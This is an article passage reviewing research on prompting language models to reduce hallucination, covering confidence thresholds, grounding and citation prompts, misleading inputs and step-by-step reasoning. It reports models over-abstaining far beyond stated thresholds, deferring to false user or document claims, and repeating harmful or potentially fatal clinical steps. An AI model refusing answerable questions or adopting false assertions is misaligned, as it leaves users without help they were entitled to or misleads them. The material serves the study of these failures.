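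A negative score can come from a lack of knowledge as well as from bad decisions about when to answer. Moon gave the released OLMo 3 the first 200 questions of SimpleQA Verified with a 75% threshold, and it scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the original SimpleQA. It declined 88% of the questions, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. Without a threshold rule, it got only 6% of the questions right, so almost any answer it gave was likely to be wrong.

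Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found that models abstain more often when the prompt sets a higher confidence threshold. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining. They told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100 and to choose option 5 if the rating fell below the threshold. They tested thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

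GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose, and was more likely to decline those it had been less confident about. It was also far too cautious. As Moon notes, it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. With 80% confidence and a stated threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. To abstain, it had to choose option 5, which meant asking a better-informed model for help. This may have led it to abstain more often than it would have if the option had simply been "I don't know".

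Gemma 3 27B barely reacted to the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. That was a reasonable way to study how Gemma uses confidence once it abstains, but the results don't show how a typical threshold prompt would perform. The researchers had also dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier part of the study.

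Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that stating a penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often models declined to answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). The models answered almost every question, even when a single mistake would cancel 100 right answers. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

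These results seem hard to reconcile with the case study by Kalai and colleagues. One possible explanation is that many of Wang and colleagues' questions require reasoning, and a model may attempt a hard problem even if it would decline a question about an obscure fact. Most of their models were also smaller or cheaper than the four in the case study. The choice between a penalty and a threshold is a less likely explanation, because Kalai and colleagues tried error penalties in a small side test and got similar results.

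### Whether models have confidence worth using

An instruction to decline uncertain questions can work better than declining at random only if the model can partly distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Several results show that models can do this. In Kalai and colleagues' runs, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions without any instruction, and 1.5% when told never to abstain. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction, so most of the questions it had declined were ones it would have got wrong.

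Moon's reply-format line also led the small models to give better answers. They were right on 84% of the questions they chose to answer, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. Moon compared this choice with a separate self-check, in which the model is given the question and its own answer in a new chat and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" serves as a score. Taking the same number of answers with the highest scores gave no clear improvement over the model's own choice. The models therefore chose which answers to give about as well as the self-check did, and their main fault was giving far too few.

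Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention. They first measured the probability that GPT-4o put on its chosen option when it could not abstain. This predicted later abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. In Gemma 3 27B, they then took the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

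The intervention supports a causal link, but the direction Kumaran and colleagues added may have encoded a preference for the abstain option as well as confidence in the answer. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstain option. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts of probability between answering and abstaining, but that measure also includes the abstain option, so it doesn't settle whether the direction encoded that preference.

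Even when confidence influences abstention, the resulting decisions can be poor. In the part of their study with no stated threshold, Kumaran and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without the option to abstain, it had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With the option and the warning, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If its underlying answers stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right, compared with 69.1% of those it gave. The probabilities it assigned to its answers were a much better guide, since a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 90% of comparisons. If it had given the same number of answers but chosen those with the highest confidence, more than 90% of them would probably have been right.

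The confidence that models state in words is a weaker guide. In eight of Moon's 12 checkpoints, at least 93% of answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more, although the 12 got only 35–61% of the questions right. Stated confidence also had little bearing on whether the checkpoints answered. They answered 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below, compared with 100 points for a model that always followed the threshold.

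Wang and colleagues conclude that models often recognise their own uncertainty but don't act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam give better support for the failure to act than for the recognition. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, with an average gap of 84 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Continuing to answer at moderate penalties would be consistent with confidence that high. Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after the fact. For penalties of 10 and above, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score stayed below 0, so declining every question would still have been better. The improvement probably came mostly from abstaining more often, since a penalty of 10 already requires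 91% confidence.

A model can decline its weakest answers if its confidence ranks its answers in roughly the right order. To follow a 75% threshold exactly, its confidence must also be numerically accurate, and most of these models' stated confidence is much too high. This would explain why a prompt can make a model cautious, but not to the degree requested. It doesn't explain everything, because Moon's small models ignored the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability.

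### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead let the model answer every question and have a program decide which answers to show. Moon did this with the true-or-false self-check. The raw scores are not reliable probabilities, so Moon first recalibrated them against questions with known answers. For example, if 60% of the answers with scores around 0.9 are right, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. The program shows an answer only if its recalibrated score exceeds the threshold. Because the program makes the comparison, raising the threshold can never let more answers through.

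At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the prompt with the reply-format line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. Per 1,000 questions, that is roughly 330 right and 130 wrong against 57 right and 13 wrong, so the external threshold scores clearly higher at a penalty of 1. All 12 checkpoints did better with the external threshold. At 75%, it answered 17% of the questions, about twice as many as the prompt did, but the difference in score was too small to be sure of. At 90%, it answered 4%, and neither method gained much over declining every question.

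These figures depend on calibrating the scores with questions from the same datasets as the test. When Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a 75% threshold and scored worse than both the reply-format prompt and declining everything. Presumably a score that indicates a right answer on a quiz question is less reliable on an obscure one. Calibrating on PopQA made the program too cautious on TriviaQA, but it still beat the reply-format prompt at a 50% threshold. Uncalibrated scores also did worse than declining everything at the 75% threshold.

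Filtering answers with an external confidence threshold isn't always better than using a good prompt. Zong and colleagues compared the I-CALM prompt with a program that showed the same number of answers, picked by stated confidence. The share of shown answers that were wrong was lower with the program for GPT-5 mini (32.3% against 35.5%), about equal for Gemini, and higher for Llama (57.1% against 51.5%). Their headline figure, a 28.7% average improvement in how well I-CALM's abstentions target errors, comes mainly from Llama, which improved by 78%, while Gemini improved by 16% and GPT-5 mini got 8% worse.

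Kalai and colleagues tested an external check that needs no calibration. The model answers a question twice, then checks in a separate prompt whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user sees the first answer. If not, the user sees "I don't know". Combined with a stated 50% threshold, this raised the net score of all four models in the case study. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30. The check takes three model calls per question and cannot catch an error that the model repeats.

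Moon's method requires one extra call per answer and a set of questions with known answers. With 100 such questions, an external threshold of 75% on the released OLMo 3 still scored below declining every question, and with 200 it scored slightly above. A developer who already has a test set of that size, drawn from real user questions, can calibrate on part of it and check the result on the rest.

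## Telling a model to keep to its sources, and other common instructions

In a grounded task, the evidence is in the prompt. A model that summarises a report doesn't have to recall facts or judge how reliable its memory is, which the models in the threshold tests judged poorly. It can compare each claim with the text and drop any the text doesn't support, though models sometimes get this comparison wrong, as the judges in the FACTS grounding test did. The user can make the same comparison, so errors are easier to catch than in a closed-book answer.

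### Quoting first, citing and deleting

In its guidance on reducing hallucinations, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommends several instructions for tasks based on supplied documents. The model should be told to use only those documents and not its general knowledge. If they are longer than about 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 English words), Anthropic suggests having the model extract word-for-word quotations first. It also suggests asking the model to cite a source for each claim and, after drafting, to look for a quotation that supports each claim and remove the claims for which it finds none.

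The guidance presents these as separate techniques, but they fit into one prompt. Take this invented report:

> In 2025 Larkfield Library lent 48,200 books, up from 43,900 in 2024. In March it extended its Saturday opening hours. Visits by children under 12 rose by 15%.

A prompt that follows the guidance could read:

> Summarise for the trustees how borrowing changed. Use only the report below, not your general knowledge.
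>
> 1. Copy the sentences that are relevant to borrowing word for word, and number them. If there are none, write "No relevant quotes found."
> 2. Write the summary from these quotations alone. After each claim, give the number of the quotation that supports it.
> 3. Check each claim against its quotation. If the quotation does not support it, delete the claim and leave empty square brackets in its place.

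Suppose the model copies out the first two sentences and drafts this:

> Larkfield Library lent 48,200 books in 2025 (1), about 10% more than in 2024 (1). Longer Saturday hours brought in more borrowers (2).

The number of books comes straight from quotation 1. The 10% appears nowhere in the report, but it follows from the two totals, so the model should keep it (an overly literal check would delete it). The claim about Saturday hours has no support, because quotation 2 gives the change in hours but not its effect, and borrowing may have risen for some other reason. Step 3 should remove that sentence.

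A careless check may miss this error, because the draft cites a real quotation on the right subject. A program that searches the report for each quotation would catch an invented one, but it would miss this error too. A person reading the claim next to the quotation would spot the problem in seconds, which is probably the best reason to ask for citations.

Quoting first can also omit useful information, because the summary can't include anything the model didn't copy out in step 1. Here the model left out the rise in children's visits, which the trustees might have wanted to know about. Anthropic recommends the techniques without giving figures for any of them, so a developer using the procedure should measure how much useful information it omits as well as how many unsupported claims it removes.

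### Tests of citation and source-only instructions

Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, put a random tag such as "(source 3626)" after every sentence of a text and asked GPT-4 and several older OpenAI models to include sources in their answers. Because the tags were random, the models could not have learned them in training, so a program can easily tell a real tag from an invented one. Of 244 tagged answers, all but one cited at least one real tag. The abstract reports that the method eliminated hallucinations with 98.88% effectiveness, and Alansari and Luqman repeat this figure in their survey as a success rate in "eliminating fabricated information".

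Feldman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained one matching tag, so their test didn't measure whether the rest of the answer came from the source. "Longer Saturday hours brought in more borrowers (source 3626)" would have passed if the tag matched, even if the source didn't support the claim. The baseline instead counted the working and broken web addresses that the models produced when they had no text. A more useful test paired questions with texts on unrelated subjects. The models mostly replied that the text did not match the question, which is what a source-only instruction is supposed to achieve.

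*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports hallucination rates with and without an instruction to abstain. Three older OpenAI models hallucinated on 30–50% of all items without the instruction. Adding it reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose remaining errors came mostly from items with conflicting evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. This is a much better trade-off than most of the closed-book instructions achieved, and it fits the idea that a model judges evidence in the prompt more reliably than its own memory.

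The evidence in that prompt may itself be wrong, or about something else. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on such evidence. If a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, one misleading text correctly gives the wage for 2016, and another falsely gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. The 959 multiple-choice questions include similar mismatches of place and of people or things that share a name. Each question has an "insufficient information" option.

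The researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without any text. When they then gave it only the true text about the wrong year, place or name, it switched to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. With the false text, it switched 75.4% of the time. An answer that repeats the false text still counts as faithful to the source, because the document supports it. An instruction to use only the supplied text therefore cannot prevent such errors, and may well cause more of them by ruling out the model's own knowledge.

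Adding a correct text brought the switches down to 0.9% for the mismatched text and 21.0% for the false one. Models followed the false text 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct text, but only 3.9% when it came after. A developer who trusts one document more than the others might therefore try putting it first. However, the texts were short, and the models were fairly small and had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first.

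The researchers then told the models to use only text that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. This roughly halved the errors caused by mismatched text, mainly because the models abstained far more often. It also lowered accuracy when the correct text was present. The instruction relies on the models to judge whether a text applies, and in a separate task they recognised only 62.4% of the mismatched texts as not applying to the question. Even when they had recognised the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only that text. Asking a model to write the date and subject beside each quotation might help it recognise mismatches, but probably wouldn't make it more likely to act on them.

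Some prompts tell a model to rely on a source without supplying its text. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to closed-book questions, hoping models would repeat more of the Wikipedia text they had memorised in training. They measured the share of 25-character sequences in the output that appear exactly in Wikipedia. In a hand check of 50 outputs per group, hallucinations appeared in 6% of the outputs with the most overlap and 20% of those with the least. Well-documented subjects may produce both more quoting and fewer errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that quoting prevents errors.

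Their best wording increased the overlap by 5–105%, depending on the model and dataset, and improved accuracy. They published ChatGPT's results for many wordings. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Added to the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 32.9% |
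| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 78.8% | 34.8% |
| "Reference Wikipedia when answering the following question." | 75.9% | 34.4% |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 73.2% | 30.2% |
| A request to go to Wikipedia's website and find direct quotes | 72.7% | 31.7% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 70.1% | 27.6% |

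At best, these instructions raise accuracy by one or two percentage points. Both wordings that ask for direct quotes lowered accuracy on both datasets, in one case by more than five points. Without a document to quote from, the model can only write something that resembles a quotation, so quote-first instructions belong in tasks that supply one.

### When the prompt contains a false detail

Users put false statements into prompts as well, usually without knowing it. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a statement about the answer attributed to either the user or a document. When a model's own answer was right and the statement was wrong, the model kept its answer only about 41% of the time if the statement came from the user, and 31% if it came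 from a document. When the model's answer was wrong and the statement was right, it adopted the statement 87–90% of the time. The models tended strongly to go along with the prompt and were not good at telling when they should.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether warning a model about inaccurate information reduces hallucination. They gave six leading models fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. Without a warning, the models hallucinated in up to 83% of cases, often explaining the invented condition in confident detail (Medical Economics, 2025). The researchers then added one line to the prompt saying that the information might be inaccurate. Senior author Eyal Klang loosely described this as cutting errors "nearly in half" in Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Halving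 the 83% rate would still leave it above 40%.

Every case in that design contained an invented term, so a model that treated every term as doubtful would have scored perfectly. A warning might also make a model dismiss a rare but real disease, and a study can detect this only if it includes correct input too.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) told models to carry out their own analysis, but the models still moved towards a clinician's view when shown one. They gave the models 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The models saw the case alone, the case with an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, or the case with a misleading list that did not. Across 21 model configurations, the expert's list raised the share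 of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models copied from it. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points.

They then tried three additions to the prompt on three of the models. One was a system prompt that described the user as an inexperienced clinician. Another put a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's input. The third used both. Each model answered every case 20 times under each condition. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was on the model's list.

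| Model | Case only | Misleading input | Misleading input with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 65.1% | All three additions closed the gap |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 67.3% | "Inexperienced clinician" removed the significant loss; 73.0% with stated doubt, 73.6% with both |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.6% | 73.7% | All three additions closed the gap |

When the prompt included a statement of doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than it had without any clinician input. None of the additions reduced the benefit of an expert's list, so a developer could add the statement of doubt to every request without knowing which users are wrong. GPT-5 had the most to recover because it ran without reasoning in this comparison. With reasoning on, misleading input lowered its score by only 1.7–4.4 points, even without the additions.

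The additions had less effect on the order of the listed diagnoses. After misleading input, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of answers without the additions and in 40.3% to 43.0% with them. The additions had little or no effect on the rankings from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The misleading input also contained harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by severity. A step counted as repeated if a model gave it at least once in 20 runs. Averaged over the three models, the additions cut the share of mildly harmful steps repeated from 53.1% to 20.7%, but the share of potentially fatal steps only from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps without any addition and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one. The percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so GPT-5 went from repeating 11 to repeating between 10 and 14, too small a difference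 to show that any addition made things worse. The results do show that a sentence in the prompt isn't a reliable safeguard against the most dangerous suggestions.

A Mount Sinai-led study from September 2026 found a similar partial effect in a much larger experiment, which tested 20 open models on 601 clinical cases where an instruction conflicted with safety. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that short reminders to verify the request or escalate it to someone else lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The study measured obedience to unsafe instructions, not false claims, so it only indirectly supports using warnings against hallucination.

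Some models are also worse at rejecting a false claim when the user states it confidently. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the AI testing company Giskard, includes false claims that the model should reject, such as conspiracy theories and medical myths. It introduces each claim either tentatively ("Could it be true that…") or confidently ("I firmly believe that…"). Ten of 17 models did significantly worse with the confident wording, by up to 15%. Lopez and colleagues got the reverse effect by adding doubt. Leaving the belief out is safer still. Lopez and colleagues suggest that clinicians who use easily swayed models should get the model's own list of diagnoses before sharing theirs.

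### Brevity, expert roles and more detail

Asking for a short answer reduces the number of claims, but it can also leave no room to correct a false assumption. One *Phare* question, taken from satirical material, is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. The shortest reply would be the name of a country, but a good reply needs at least a sentence to explain that there is no such plan.

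Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models on questions drawn from satire, using neutral system prompts and ones that asked for brief answers. When told to be brief, 11 of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

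The published counts suggest that each question was asked with either a neutral prompt or one requesting brevity, not both. If the questions in the "brief" group were harder, every model would have looked worse on them. With more than 400 questions in each group, this could explain some of the smaller differences but is unlikely to explain a drop of 20%. All 17 models have since had successors, and none was a reasoning model, so the size of the effect today is unknown. The mechanism is plausible enough that a prompt asking for brevity should make an exception for false assumptions, for example: "Answer in one sentence, but if the question assumes something untrue, explain that instead." Asking for brevity can also reduce abstention, as it did in Moon's tests.

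Telling the model that it is an expert has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Weller and colleagues found that the "expert editor" wording lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 4.6 points on TriviaQA and 2.7 on Natural Questions. That wording also has the model state its confidence in an answer it hasn't yet given, and either part could have caused the drop. *Phare* doesn't isolate the effect of the expert role, because one prompt in each of its neutral and brief groups called the model an expert. Anthropic's sample prompts assign roles such as "our Data Protection Officer", but its guidance doesn't list roles among the ways to reduce hallucinations.

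A role can specify which audience a model should write for or which parts of a document matter, but it doesn't add any facts. A model that imitates an expert may also imitate the expert's confidence. In the clinical study, the prompt that helped described the user as inexperienced, presumably because this gave the model a reason to check what it had been told.

More detail in the task description helps if it supplies something the model would otherwise have to make up. *Phare* tested this by having models turn requests into software commands, such as a restaurant search that needs a location and a radius. When the request left out a required value, models tended to invent one instead of withholding the command, and accuracy fell more than with any other change to the request. Adding surplus information also lowered accuracy, but by less.

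Detail that argues for a particular answer is riskier. When Lopez and colleagues suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned its correct one 45.7% of the time if the suggestion came with supporting reasons and 16.5% of the time if it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. Leaving out the reasons therefore doesn't help with every model, and a user who wants an independent answer should leave out the suggested diagnosis too.

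Anthropic's sample prompt for analysing a company acquisition includes more useful detail. It lists the topics to cover (financial projections, integration risks and regulatory hurdles) and gives the model a sentence to use if the report lacks the necessary information. A prompt that lists topics needs such a sentence so that the model has an acceptable way to leave a section empty, for example if the report doesn't mention any regulatory hurdles.

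## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers often helps it retrieve a fact it would otherwise miss. The reasoning also adds more statements that can be wrong, and it makes some models less likely to decline a question they can't answer.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning, and models that reason anyway

Chain-of-thought prompts come in two forms. "Let's think step by step" is a zero-shot prompt, because it contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt, the form that Wei and colleagues tested, gives the model solved examples to imitate instead. An invented few-shot prompt for factual questions could look like this:

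> Example 1: Was the composer of *The Firebird* born before the Eiffel Tower opened? Igor Stravinsky composed *The Firebird*. He was born in 1882, and the tower opened in 1889. Answer: yes.
>
> Example 2: Who tuned Stravinsky's piano in 1910? I know some facts about Stravinsky's life in 1910, but not who tuned his piano. Answer: I don't know.
>
> Now answer this question in the same way: Where was the chess player Ilse Varga born?

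Worked examples take longer to write than a single phrase, but they give more control over how long the reasoning is and where the answer appears. They can also show the model how to finish when it lacks a fact, as the second example does.

A reasoning model needs neither form, because its developer has trained it to write long reasoning before every answer. Users instead control the reasoning with a setting, such as an effort level, a length limit or an on/off switch. In Qwen3, a family of open models, the software turns reasoning off by putting an empty reasoning section into the prompt, so the model goes straight to the answer (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*). As Yu and colleagues point out, some providers show the full reasoning, some a summary and some nothing, so users can't always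 check the steps.

Adding "think step-by-step" to a prompt still has a small effect on reasoning models. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the phrase to closed-book questions for four of these models. They also forced the three open models to answer without reasoning. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on TriviaQA, then on Natural Questions.

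| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2%, 24.6% | 60.1%, 30.7% | 61.2%, 32.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4%, 23.1% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 56.1%, 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8%, 6.8% | 12.7%, 7.4% | 12.8%, 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.8%, 57.0% | 91.5%, 58.1% |

The phrase added 0.8 percentage points on average, or about one more correct answer per hundred, and only four of the eight differences were statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning about facts unless asked, whereas in mathematics they already do. GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, doesn't fit that contrast. The phrase raised its maths score by 1.2 points, more than it raised its score on either set of factual questions.

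Turning off reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on average. Some of that loss may come from forcing models to work in a way they rarely did in training. Even so, whether a model reasons probably matters much more than the wording used to request reasoning.

### How written steps can help

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Checking whether 9,677 is prime takes a series of divisions, which is more than the model can do while producing the first word of an answer. If it writes out the divisions, each result becomes text it can use in the next step.

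Reasoning also helps with questions that have no steps of this kind, such as where someone was born. *Thinking to Recall* tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. One is that the extra text gives the model more computation, regardless of its content. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on *SimpleQA Verified* rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model benefited from the filler's length as well as from being in reasoning mode.

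With its own reasoning, the model scored about 27.9% and 56.9%. For a single answer, meaningless filler therefore seems to have provided most of the gain, though results on *SimpleQA Verified* got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. Early studies found no benefit from filler in older models, which had no training in long reasoning.

The other explanation is that the model recalls related facts as it reasons. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when a question counted as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right. Meaningless filler of similar length did much worse. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the first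 nine. Given filler instead, it named the seventh king.

This suggests that a model without a reasoning mode might benefit from an instruction such as "First list what you know about the subject, then answer." The experiment doesn't test that instruction, because the facts came from a model that was already reasoning.

Reasoning helps much less when the model never stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered at most 20% of such facts, and some of those answers may have been good guesses.

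### How an early mistake spreads

Suppose an answer depends on five facts, and the model recalls each correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model gets all five right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Reasoning through the five facts is then worthwhile only if a direct answer would be right less than 59% of the time. This assumes that the model never corrects its errors. If it corrects half of them, it gets all five facts right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

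A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still answer correctly. For example, it may recall the wrong year for one of Varga's tournaments but name the right birthplace. If the user sees the reasoning, though, the wrong year is another unsupported claim, and a tester who grades the whole output has to count it.

Answering before reasoning can also cause errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and justified whichever answer they had given. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, and ChatGPT 39.9%.

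The justifications often contained claims that the models identified as false when asked about them separately. For example, GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked about Hale in a new chat, it answered that he had gone to Bowdoin. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for cases where a model's wrong answer leads it to generate further false claims that are consistent with that answer.

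Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model cannot solve in one step, and every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that habitually began with the opposite answer would score very low. The low scores therefore don't reflect how often these models were wrong in ordinary use.

Adding "Let's think step by step" moved the answer to the end and removed most of the errors. The models made no errors on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Snowballing still occurred within the reasoning. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then chose the flight that didn't exist. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved a claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately.

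Both models are long out of date, and reasoning models reason before answering by default. The result still matters when reasoning is off or a model has no reasoning mode. In those cases, prompts for questions that take several steps should ask for the answer last rather than use an instruction like "Answer yes or no, then explain."

*Thinking to Recall* looked for the same problem in a reasoning model. It sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning 100 times for each question and checked every stated fact with a search tool. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

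Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because they lead to more wrong facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question and still found that wrong facts went with wrong answers. They fitted a line to the two success rates for each question and got slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean wrong facts made no difference. Some of those rates come from only ten samples, and the resulting random noise also pulls a slope below 1, so the true effect may be smaller. Yu and colleagues add that the researchers observed the wrong facts rather than inserting them. Something else, such as low confidence, may have caused both the wrong fact and the wrong answer.

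Keeping only the samples whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This requires a search tool to check the reasoning, and the same tool could be used to check the answer.

### Right answers that reasoning overturns

Reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy yet cause it to miss some questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Wang and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with reasoning off and on, and sorted the questions by whether the answer was right in each setting.

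| Model size (parameters) | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right with reasoning | Right, then wrong with reasoning | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| 4 billion | 48.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 34.0% |
| 8 billion | 36.1% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | 30.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| 32 billion | 28.6% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 54.9% |

Reasoning helped every model overall, by about 7 percentage points for the smallest and 4 for the largest. But in the three largest models, for every ten answers it corrected, it made about six correct answers wrong.

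Every figure in the table is a share of all the questions. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe the 7.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model as a share of the answers that were originally right, which understates the loss. That model answered 52.2% of the questions correctly without reasoning, so it lost about 14% of its right answers. By the same calculation, the smallest model lost 22% and the largest 10%. Larger models kept a larger share of their right answers, even though the share of all questions that went from right to wrong barely changed.

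Wang and colleagues call these cases "thinking-induced hallucination". In the reasoning, they often found phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", after which the model moved away from the correct answer. Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway, since a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. To measure how many errors the reasoning causes, a tester would also need to compare two runs with reasoning off.

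A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether step-by-step reasoning fixed a mistake or introduced one. Asking the question both with and without step-by-step reasoning gives some warning, because if the answers disagree and the question has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong.

### Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

Many reasoning models let the user choose how long they think. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer thinking helps with factual work. They ran 14 models on SimpleQA, the closed-book questions from FACTS, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. The prompt told most of the models to answer only when they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not get this instruction because it made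 them decline more than 80% of the questions.

Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at the highest setting but got about the same number of questions right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

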